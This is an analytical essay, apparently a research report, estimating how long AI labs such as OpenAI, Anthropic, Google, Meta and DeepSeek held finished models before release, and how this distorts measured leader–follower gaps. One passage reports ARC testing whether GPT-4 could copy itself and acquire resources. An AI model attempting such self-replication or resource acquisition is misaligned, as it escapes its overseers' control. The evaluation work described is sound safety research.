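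Cheng and colleagues wanted to know how current a model's knowledge of a particular source is. The 2019 estimate was useful for that, but it is a poor guide to when a lab trained the model. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the method's estimates with the known cutoffs of 13 models and found an average error of 2.71 years. They got closer with a grammatical test, in which they gave each model the opening "In 2022 there", changed the year, and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a past-tense verb such as "was" or a present or future one such as "is" or "will". The first year for which the past tense was no longer more likely differed from the cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. That error, about ten months, is still longer than most of the holding periods that analysts would want to measure.

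The perplexity method's errors distort a trend even more because they are much larger for newer models. For the five models with a cutoff in September 2020, the estimates were six months too early. For the five with a cutoff in December 2023, they were three to more than five years too early, averaging about four and a half. Measuring holds from these estimated dates to each release would make the holds appear to grow by about four years because of the error alone. The method also requires a model's word probabilities, which, as Pęzik and colleagues point out, limits it to open models. It therefore cannot date the closed models that usually lead.

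### First internal use

Labs release many new models with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Some cards mention that employees used the model before release, but few give the date they started. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview does, dating employees' first access to 24 February, six weeks before the release. Before giving them access, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether an early version was safe to use on the company's own systems.

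Six weeks could overstate the hold, because the employees received only the "first early version". On 7 April, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, for defending software against attack, and decided against general availability. If only general releases count, the hold continued after that date and six weeks is too short.

Other cards are even less specific. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) collects several examples. Anthropic wrote that employees used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, and that it used Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release. OpenAI mentioned internal use of a "pre-final version" of GPT-5.5. Without dates, outsiders can't use these statements to work out how long each model was held back. Even an exact date of first internal use could be earlier than the date the model was ready, because internal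 use can start before training ends, as it did with Opus 4.6.

### What the law requires

Regulators in California, and soon in New York, receive some information about internal models, but neither state requires developers to publish the date a model was ready. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If a developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million, it must assess the risk of catastrophe from using the model internally and send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

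A developer must also publish a report when it deploys a new model. The report must include the release date, which outsiders would learn anyway. Giving testers such as METR access to a model does not require a report, because access for evaluation is not deployment under the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will send confidential summaries about internal use to a new state office every three months. They will also publish a report that includes the release date before deploying a model.

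Even regulators may not learn when a model was ready. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that both states receive summaries of risk rather than the underlying test results, and cannot independently check those summaries. New York will have a register of developers, but not of the models they use internally. At best, a summary might let an official work out the quarter in which a lab began using a model.

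It is unsettled whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally, and Pistillo sets out both sides. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which could include service within the company. But it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and a lab could argue that its internal use falls under this exemption.

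The EU's code of practice asks developers to report how they have used each model, including to develop other models. Kwon and Casper find that these detailed reports become due when a model goes on the market, so they would not reveal a model that a lab was still holding. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither the code nor California's law specifies what developers must tell the public about internal models. They suggest that labs report benchmark scores for their internal models after every major update, or at least every 90 days. If labs published those scores, outsiders could usually date a new capability to within three months.

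### Minimums, maximums and ambiguous figures

| Evidence | What it gives for the hold | Usual error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers' access | Minimum | Too short, unless the testers had an unfinished version | GPT-5: at least 4 weeks |
| Anonymous test version | Minimum | Too short, unless the lab tested a different version | None with a confirmed date |
| Declared training cutoff | Maximum | Too long, because it includes most of training | Claude Opus 4.5: about 3 months; Opus 4.6: about 5 |
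| Detected training cutoff | Maximum | Too long, sometimes by years | gpt-oss-120b: detected cutoff 10 months before the declared one |
| "Finished training" | Ambiguous | Too long if it means the end of pretraining | GPT-4: 7 months |
| First internal use | Ambiguous | Too long if the early version was weaker, too short if the lab had the capability earlier | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 weeks |
| Legally required reports | No public figure | Summaries on internal use stay confidential | California: summaries every 3 months |

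## How long leading closed labs held their models, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and set off a race to release rival chatbots. Many people who follow the industry believe this race stopped leading labs from holding back finished models. If so, the leaders' holding periods shrank after 2022, which on its own would make followers look further behind. Checking this requires holding periods from before and after ChatGPT, measured the same way.

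### GPT-4

The best-known long hold is GPT-4's. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model "finished training in August of 2022". OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. People disagree about how much of that time OpenAI spent waiting.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck takes August to be the end of pretraining only. If so, OpenAI still had to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. The system card fits this reading. In it, OpenAI wrote that the base model, the direct product of pretraining, was hard for outside experts to use to test for dangerous behaviour. The experts instead had access to GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and to later versions leading up to GPT-4-launch, the released model.

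GPT-4 also became more capable during those months. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) access to several early versions, and ARC tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources on its own. ARC did not have access to the final version, which could process longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems.

Most of the differences OpenAI describes between GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch are in behaviour, such as refusing to help plan an attack. Time spent making an already capable model safer counts as part of the hold, and OpenAI started that work quickly. It had been revising its launch plans since early August 2022, and it began recruiting outside experts that month.

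Microsoft introduced its Bing chatbot, which ran on an early form of GPT-4, on 7 February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 itself. Users soon reported inaccurate and sometimes unhinged answers, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. If the Bing version was roughly as capable as the one OpenAI launched, OpenAI held GPT-4 for between five weeks and seven months.

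The estimate of how long OpenAI held GPT-4 depends mostly on GPT-4-early. If OpenAI needed a month or two to make GPT-4-early, and it was nearly as capable as the final model, the hold was five or six months. If problem-solving improved a lot after that version, the hold could have been only two or three months.

### The first Claude and Google's LaMDA

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core Views on AI Safety*. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* for TIME, writes that training ended in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems.

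Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV. The hold was between six and seven months if counted from the end of August 2022, or about ten to twelve months if counted from spring 2022. The two starting dates may refer to different versions or stages of training. Both counts could be too long, because Anthropic may have kept improving Claude until the launch. Amodei has said that an early version existed before ChatGPT. If that version was roughly as capable as the one Anthropic released, the hold was at least three and a half months.

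Claude's wait affected the measured gap less than one would expect from these numbers. Perrigo describes ChatGPT as a similar product. If it was about as capable as the Claude that Anthropic was holding back, the public got that level of capability in November 2022, not March 2023. In that case, closed labs as a group held it back for only about three months, counting from the end of August, or up to nine, counting from the spring. Anthropic also said that it began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, and a release timed that way has little effect on the public frontier.

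Google's wait was longer, but its start is harder to date. Its researchers first described a chatbot called Meena in early 2020, according to 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* (2023). The team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form. A former product manager told the Journal that Google's leaders refused because they thought it fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness. The team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, and Google showed two prerecorded conversations with it in May 2021. A year later, Google considered releasing a version but dropped the idea after engineer Blake Lemoine caused a controversy inside the company by concluding that LaMDA was sentient.

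In March 2023, 22 months after demonstrating LaMDA, Google gave a limited number of people access to Bard, a chatbot built on it, as *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War* reported at the time. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. Google disagrees that it had a finished product. A spokesman told the Journal that a research prototype is a long way from something safe for people to use every day, and Google said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years. The May 2021 model was therefore probably weaker than Bard, which would make 22 months an overestimate of how long Google held back a finished model.

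ChatGPT helped end both waits. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei explains that Anthropic felt able to release Claude once another company had started the race. He guesses that holding Claude back gained the world "a few months". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared a "code red" in December 2022, and Google later said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

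The cases of LaMDA and the first Claude are good evidence that competition can end a hold, but weaker evidence of how long labs usually waited before ChatGPT. Journalists wrote about these models because Google and Anthropic had held them back for so long and a rival then became famous. A model finished in 2021 and released a month later would not have drawn that kind of coverage.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

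In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from late January 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet "9-12 months ago", or between late January and late April 2024. Anthropic released two models under that name, one on 20 June 2024 and an improved one on 22 October.

| Version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hold if training ended in late January | Hold if training ended in late April |
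|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 5 months | 2 months |
| October 2024 | 9 months | 6 months |

Amodei did not say which version he meant, but elsewhere in the essay he describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as coming out 15 months after GPT-4, which points to the June 2024 version. Two to five months is therefore the better estimate. If the October version shared the June version's pretraining, Anthropic spent most of the six to nine months before its release improving the model.

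Even two to five months may be an overestimate. If Amodei was giving the date for pretraining, as Buck thinks OpenAI was with GPT-4, Anthropic still had post-training to do after that. He could also have meant that training ran from January to April, which would mean it ended about two months before the release.

It is much harder to determine how long OpenAI held o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI trained this skill by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and the training rewards what works. Buck writes that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project known as Q* already existed, to the release of o1-preview in September 2024.

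OpenAI almost certainly held o1-preview for less than ten months. Q* shows that OpenAI had the idea, and perhaps a prototype, but not that the prototype was as good as o1-preview. Amodei observed that this kind of training was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. With a method improving that fast, a model from November 2023 was probably far behind one from September 2024. OpenAI held o1-preview for at least nine days, since METR had it for that long before its release. This range is too wide to show whether OpenAI held o1 for longer than GPT-4 or released it almost at once.

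The secrecy may have mattered more to the true lag than the delay in release. Rivals could not copy a method they had not heard of, so ten months of secrecy could have left them further behind, even if OpenAI held the finished model for only a few weeks. Buck has heard, though, that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about the method.

### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test new models for dangers. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarises the report, saying the time fell from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, citing the same report, says testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster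 to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

OpenAI was improving GPT-4 and preparing to launch it during the same months it was testing it, so the drop in testing time does not show that the hold shrank by nearly six months. A lab can also have a short testing period and still wait for other reasons. OpenAI announced o3 nearly four months before releasing it, even though testers reportedly had only days to test it.

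Some testing happens before the hold begins. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. A lab that tests earlier in development may shorten the hold without giving testers less time. OpenAI also said that automation had made testing more efficient, so a week of testing in 2025 may have covered more than a week in 2022.

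The report is still evidence that OpenAI was in more of a hurry in 2025 than in 2022, but we can't work out from it how many months OpenAI saved.

### Mythos Preview and staged release

In 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. It had found that the model could discover unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write programs to exploit them, and it wanted defenders to have this ability first. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction.

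The public got a comparable model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 was a new model, not a renamed Mythos Preview. Its safeguards pass requests about hacking or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also released the same parameters without those safeguards to trusted partners, as Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests, so the two can count as roughly equal in capability.

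That level therefore has several possible release dates.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of this level | Time since 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's employees | None |
| 7 April | Selected partners, for defending software | 6 weeks |
| 9 June | The public, without the full hacking and biology abilities | 15 weeks |
| Not at the June launch | The public, with the full abilities | More than 15 weeks |

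Counting from April instead of June adds nine weeks to any follower's measured lag. An analyst who counts from the first official release, as scaling01 did for Mythos Preview, starts in April. A chart based on Arena's ratings would start in June, with the general release. For hacking ability, even June is too early, because Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks.

Access can also shrink after release. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) notes that Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June. After that, subscribers had to pay for their usage until the company had enough computing capacity. A shortage of capacity can thus limit who gets a model even after the lab has decided it is safe to release.

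Older models had staged releases too. People could use GPT-4 through Bing before OpenAI launched it, and ending the hold at the Bing launch would cut its maximum from seven months to about six. An analyst needs one rule for when every model's hold ends, such as the first day anyone could sign up. If the hold ends at the release to partners for Mythos Preview but at the public release for older models, the increase in hold times will look smaller than it was.

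thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019, that its developer at first kept from the public entirely. LaMDA and the first Claude might seem to be counterexamples. The difference is that Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview on 7 April, while the public knew nothing of Claude in the summer of 2022. Outsiders could see how capable the 2026 model was while they waited for it. If they put those results on the chart, the gap would stop looking too small two months before the general release.

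OpenAI also had a strong unreleased model in October 2026, when it posted hundreds of mathematics papers the model had written. The papers show that the model was working by 6 October, but estimating a range for its hold would require a ready date and a release date, and neither is available.

### Delaying a release or delaying the next model

A lab that keeps a model from its customers can still use it. Anthropic used Mythos Preview "heavily" internally for coding, generating data and other tasks while the public had no access. Holding back a release does not slow the leading lab's research, and could speed it up if the lab gives its researchers the chips that customers would have used.

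Delaying training, or keeping a new model from the lab's own researchers, differs from holding back a finished model because it delays the completion of the next one. Suppose Alder is eight months ahead of Birch and both labs hold their models for one month. If Alder finishes its next model on time but releases it two months late, the measured lag falls to six months while the true lag stays at eight. If Alder instead pauses training for two months, it both finishes and releases the model two months late, so the measured and true lags both fall to six months. The release dates are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether the true lag has changed.

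OpenAI slowed its training in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models and a hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was responding to a security incident and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. A two-week pause in training cuts the leader's true advantage by up to two weeks, so recording it as a longer holding period would correct the trend in the wrong direction.

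Anthropic, by contrast, delayed its employees' use of Mythos Preview by only 24 hours, for a safety check. Holding back the public release of a model that employees already use shrinks the measured lag for the current level, because the release is late. If the model speeds up research, the hold also increases the true lag for the next level, because the leader has a better tool than its followers.

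Little evidence suggests that this second effect was large in early 2026. Anthropic attributed the unusually big gains in Mythos Preview to causes other than AI speeding up its research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research and development.

### Did the holds get shorter?

The table below collects the ranges for the closed models with the most useful dates.

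| Model and general release | Range for the hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bard, built on LaMDA, March 2023 | Up to 22 months, probably far less | Public demonstration of an earlier version |
| Claude 1, March 2023 | 3.5 to 12 months | Company statements about training |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5 weeks to 7 months | Use in Bing; end of training |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Around 2.5 months or less | Testers' access to unfinished versions |
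| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 2 to 5 months | Chief executive's statement about training |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 9 days to 10 months | Tester's access; existence of Q* |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 4 weeks to over 10 months | Tester's access; reported training cutoff |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | At least 12 days | Tester's access to the final version |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 11 days to 3 months | Tester's access; training cutoff |
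| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 days to 5 months | Tester's access; training cutoff |
| Mythos level, June 2026 | About 15 weeks | First internal use of an early version |

Most of the well-known figures for how long labs held older models are maximums based on the end of training, while most of those for newer models are minimums based on testers' access. Comparing the two would show a decline even if no lab had changed anything. For example, the figures fall from seven months for GPT-4 to four weeks for GPT-5, but the first is a maximum and the second is a minimum.

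Comparing figures of the same kind is safer, and two such comparisons show a decline in holding times between early 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's statements about training imply that it held the first Claude for more than six months but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, for no more than five. OpenAI began recruiting outside testers about seven months before it released GPT-4, while outsiders had GPT-4o for about two and a half months and METR had o1-preview for nine days. Unlike Anthropic's figures, OpenAI's may partly reflect how early it chose to let testers in.

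Competition is the obvious explanation. Buck argues that companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, and that OpenAI, whose lead has shrunk since ChatGPT, probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months again. Anthropic's and Google's stated reasons for ending their waits fit this explanation well, as does the report of shorter testing at OpenAI.

A sceptic can still reasonably say that hold times show no clear trend. A constant hold of two months falls within the range for every model in the table from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. The only clear evidence of longer holds at the start of the period is the first Claude, which Anthropic kept back under a policy that other labs did not share.

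Informed guesses about recent models are also close to two months. Buck estimates working inside a leading AI company is worth about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future, and the company staff Buck asked gave a similar median answer. METR assumed OpenAI had its models 60 days before release. Neither figure is a measured holding period. Buck's estimate covers all information useful for AI safety, including how companies train their models to behave well, and compares insiders with a well-connected outsider who already hears rumours. Buck thinks insiders no longer learn about capabilities much sooner than everyone else.

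The argument that holds are now getting longer rests on Mythos Preview and on forecasts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. Twenty gave clear answers to a narrower question about models able to speed up AI research. Ten of them expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government.

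The most common reason participants gave for holding back a model, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing it also helps competitors. In ten interviews, researchers mentioned the shortage of computing power. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling that computing to customers would be a waste. Another expected labs to keep their largest models and sell smaller ones trained to imitate them. The main argument for releasing models, also raised in ten interviews, was that labs need money. A startup founder pointed out that they have to raise billions of dollars every year and need growing revenue to show investors.

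These are opinions about the future from the 25 of 182 invitees who accepted, and they concern models that can do much of a researcher's job. They aren't evidence that holds had already lengthened by 2025. Buck expects much the same reversal, but only if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals. Anthropic, though, restricted Mythos Preview because it was worried about attackers, and it released a safeguarded model of the same level nine weeks after the restricted launch.

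Mythos is still a reversal at one lab. Anthropic held it for 15 weeks, longer than the roughly three months it could have held Opus 4.5, though shorter than the five-month maximum for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's announcement that it was keeping a working model from the public is stronger evidence of a reversal. If the April date is used instead, the hold lasted only six weeks and there was no reversal.

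The table also limits how much the leaders' hold could have changed, which the break-even test needs. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the hold could have shrunk by as much as six and a half months or grown by almost two. It most likely shrank by two to four months, with most of that fall probably coming before the middle of 2024. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it could have shrunk by about four and a half months or grown by one. The evidence weakly suggests a small fall over this period.

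With the June date, Anthropic's 2026 hold is between two weeks and three months longer than its hold on Opus 4.5. The increase for closed labs as a group would be smaller if OpenAI or Google had released an equally capable model before June.

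## How long open-weight and Chinese labs held theirs

The measured gap grows when the leading lab releases its finished models sooner. Quicker releases can therefore explain the convergence of 2024 and 2025 only if they came from Meta, DeepSeek and the other labs that were catching up. In 2025 these labs released models almost as soon as they were finished, but the explanation also requires that they waited longer before then.

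### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is an hour's work by one AI chip, and describes a cluster of 2,048 chips. On that cluster, training took about 57 days, so it must have begun by the end of October. A start at the end of October would mean DeepSeek released V3 as soon as it was finished, but if training began earlier, DeepSeek may have held the finished model for a while.

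Almost all of that time went to pretraining. Post-training used only 5,000 GPU hours, or about two and a half hours on the whole cluster. It surely took more calendar time, since people had to prepare data and check results. But counting from the end of pretraining should exaggerate V3's hold much less than GPT-4's.

During post-training, DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, so it could not have finished V3 before some version of R1 existed. Results for an R1 preview became public in November 2024. If the R1 model it used was no older than that preview, DeepSeek held V3 for less than two months.

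The full R1 came out on 20 January 2025. Counting from the November preview gives a hold of seven to eleven weeks, but the preview was probably a weaker model. DeepSeek built the released R1 on V3's base model, which may not have existed in November. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the newsletter Interconnects, guessed that DeepSeek was finishing R1's training around the time it released V3 or soon after. That would make the hold less than about four weeks.

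### Fast or well timed?

DeepSeek released R1 on the day of President Trump's inauguration. Heim and Huang, two AI policy analysts writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk that month, thought DeepSeek had chosen the date to shake American confidence. They compared the timing to Huawei launching a product while the US commerce secretary was visiting China, and pointed out that the preview results had been public since November.

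Lambert and Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, saw less planning in it. In an early 2025 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*), Patel noted that DeepSeek released V3 the day after Christmas, when few people were paying attention. He thought the company wanted R1 out before Chinese New Year and was otherwise "just shipping as fast as they can". Lambert added that internal reviews and testing with governments slow American labs down. He argued that when models everywhere are improving quickly, releasing sooner also makes a lab's model look better.

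The two accounts differ more about DeepSeek's motive than about how long it waited. Even if DeepSeek held R1 for the inauguration, it released the model only 25 days after V3, so the delay probably lasted only weeks.

However, Patel and Lambert's case, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its main American example, describes how labs behaved at one moment. If DeepSeek had always released its models within weeks, its speed would not have affected the trend.

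### GLM, Kimi and Qwen

The most direct figure for any follower comes from Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models. ChinaTalk interviewed its director of product, Zixuan Li, in November 2025, and The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts* includes the transcript. When Lambert, one of the hosts, asked how long Z.ai takes to release a model after training ends, Li answered, "Several hours." Z.ai runs its own evaluations, prepares a table of results and perhaps a blog post, and publishes the model without first sending it to Arena or Artificial Analysis. Li would have liked a week to line up partners, but sometimes had to tell them a new model was two or three hours away.

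The hold as defined here could still be longer than several hours, because a version from a few weeks earlier in training might already have had roughly the same capability. But Z.ai evidently waited very little at the end.

In Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*, also from November 2025, Lambert wrote that Chinese labs release models "way faster". He guessed that Anthropic was the slowest, sometimes taking months, with OpenAI in between. He also put the gap in raw performance between closed and open models at four to six months or more. A month earlier, Epoch AI had used release dates to estimate a gap of about three months. Longer holds at the closed labs could explain the difference, but Lambert's figure was a guess, and he may have had different abilities in mind.

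Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, has two release dates. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July. Willison (2026) confirmed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot released them that day. An analyst comparing China with the United States would probably use the first date, but one comparing open models with closed ones could reasonably use the second, which makes the hold at least 11 days.

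That choice matters more for Alibaba's Qwen models. Until mid-2026, Alibaba sold access to its largest models through its cloud business and did not release their weights. Such a model counts as a Chinese release on the day customers can use it, but it counts as closed in a comparison of open and closed models. So which Qwen models Alibaba opened matters at least as much as how quickly it released them.

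### The wait for DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's next big model, V4, took much longer. Lambert was already calling it "constantly pending" in November 2025, and DeepSeek released it on 24 April 2026, 15 months after R1. If V4 had been finished but unreleased for much of that time, the followers' holds would have grown sharply.

V4's capability makes a hold of up to three months easier to believe than one of five. Chris McGuire reports in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that DeepSeek itself compared V4's reasoning to that of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and put it three to six months behind the best models. DeepSeek released V4 five months after Opus 4.5 came out, so a five-month hold would mean that DeepSeek had matched Opus 4.5 by the day of its release, despite having far fewer chips.

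DeepSeek was also still working on V4 after releasing it. In July 2026, Lambert wrote that V4 was expected to leave "preview" soon, which fits a lab releasing an unfinished model better than one holding back a finished model.

Some of the delay may still count as a hold. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips, and if it did so after training, it was holding a finished model for product work. DeepSeek also admitted that it lacked the chips to serve the larger version to most customers. It released that version anyway, but the shortage may have delayed the launch.

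### Registration and closed flagships

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. These requirements could have delayed the first Chinese chatbots by weeks or months. They apply to services for the public in China, so they are less of an obstacle to publishing weights. If Li's account is right, they can't have added much time between training and release at Z.ai by late 2025.

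*Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a newer, broader draft from China's commerce ministry that would require government approval before companies share frontier models abroad. Approval would be automatic for open-source technology. The draft was not yet law in October 2026, so it is not evidence about holds up to then, but it could lengthen later ones.

Companies' decisions about which models to open have probably mattered more. Li said Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024 and changed course after seeing how famous R1 had made DeepSeek. When a lab starts opening its best models, open models catch up with closed ones even if no lab trains a better model or finishes one sooner. This helps people who want to download models, but it isn't evidence that the labs have become more capable.

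By 2026 some Chinese labs were considering not releasing their very largest models. After visiting Chinese labs, Lambert told Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, that some saw no need to release these models because almost nobody else could run them. He expected labs to sell access instead. But in July Moonshot released K3's weights, and Alibaba promised to release the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8.

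DeepSeek set its own release conditions on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model now needs one approval for DeepSeek's own service and another for release as open weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports restrictions on opening some models. If the second approval takes longer, the measured gap between open and closed models will grow, but the gap between China and the United States will not necessarily change.

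### From Meta to the Chinese labs

Until late 2024 the best open-weight models came mostly from Meta. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, was released in July 2024. When Meta released two smaller Llama 3 models that April, it said the largest was still in training, so it held the finished model for at most about three months, and probably less.

Meta had some reasons to be slower than DeepSeek to release models. Lambert recalls that Meta gave Llama 2 so much safety training that it refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. He also says legal review is one of the tasks that discourage big American companies from releasing open models. Neither remark shows how many weeks Meta spent on this work.

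DeepSeek-V3 then became the leading open model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the GPU hours. The lead has since passed from one Chinese lab to another. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Z.ai's model took first place on Artificial Analysis's index in February 2026, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 as leaders at other times.

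"The follower" in a chart of open models is Meta at the start and a Chinese lab at the end. The follower's holding period can therefore fall even if no lab changes how long it holds its models. Suppose Alder, the closed leader, always holds its models for two months. Birch, an open-weight lab, holds its models for three months, and Elm, a newer open-weight lab, for half a month. If Birch is the first open lab to reach one capability level and Elm is the first to reach the next, the follower's holding period falls from three months to half a month.

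| | Earlier level: Birch | Later level: Elm |
|---|---|---|
| True lag behind Alder | 8 months | 8 months |
| Open lab's hold | 3 months | 0.5 months |
| Alder's hold | 2 months | 2 months |
| Measured lag | 9 months | 6.5 months |

The measured lag falls by two and a half months, although the open labs are no closer to Alder.

The effect is smaller if Elm leads only because it releases sooner. Suppose Birch is again ready eight months after Alder at the later level and would release in month 11, while Elm is ready in month 9.5 and releases in month 10. Elm's release sets the measured catch-up date, but Birch had the capability from month 8, so the open labs' effective hold as a group is two months rather than Elm's half month. The measured lag is eight months, only one month less than before. Subtracting one lab's usual hold from another's can therefore exaggerate the distortion.

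This handover matters only for the comparison of open and closed models. Meta is American, so it was never the follower in the comparison between China and the United States.

### How far the followers' holds could have moved

| Model and release | Range for the hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Up to 3 months | Meta's statement that it was still training in April |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Probably under 2 months | Its training on an R1-series model |
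| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Up to 11 weeks, probably under 4 | November preview; release of V3 |
| GLM models, 2025 | Several hours after training | Li's statement |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | Probably up to 3 months | Comparison with Opus 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 weights, July 2026 | At least 11 days | Earlier launch on Moonshot's own service |

For open-weight labs, Meta's three-month maximum from 2024 must also serve as the maximum for 2023. If Meta waited that long and the Chinese labs now wait only hours, the followers' holding time fell by three months. If Meta released Llama almost at once and a three-month wait for V4 was typical of 2026, the holding time grew by three months. Li and Lambert's accounts make the second case unlikely. A fall of zero to two months is more plausible, and the switch from Meta to Chinese labs could account for all of it.

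The range for Chinese labs is less certain because its starting point depends on how long registration delayed their models in 2023. If registration added no more than three months, their holds also shortened by about three months at most. Some Chinese labs may have released models within days all along, in which case their holds hardly changed.

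## Did the gap between open and closed models collapse?

Open-weight labs now often release a model within weeks or even hours of finishing it. If they used to wait three months, the longest delay consistent with the evidence, that change alone shortened the measured gap by about three months. The best-known reports of a collapse seem to describe bigger falls, but some of them give the gap in rating points rather than months.

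### The fall in Arena ratings

Stanford HAI's statement that the gap "had nearly disappeared" is based mainly on Arena ratings. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports that the best closed model was rated 8% higher than the best open model in January 2024, but only 1.7% higher by February 2025 (1,385 points to 1,362).

These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would turn the 8% into about 4% without changing any predicted votes. Differences in points are more meaningful, and the rating formula converts them into predicted votes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives three such differences.

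| Date | Best open model | Closed lead in points | Closed model's expected share of decided votes |
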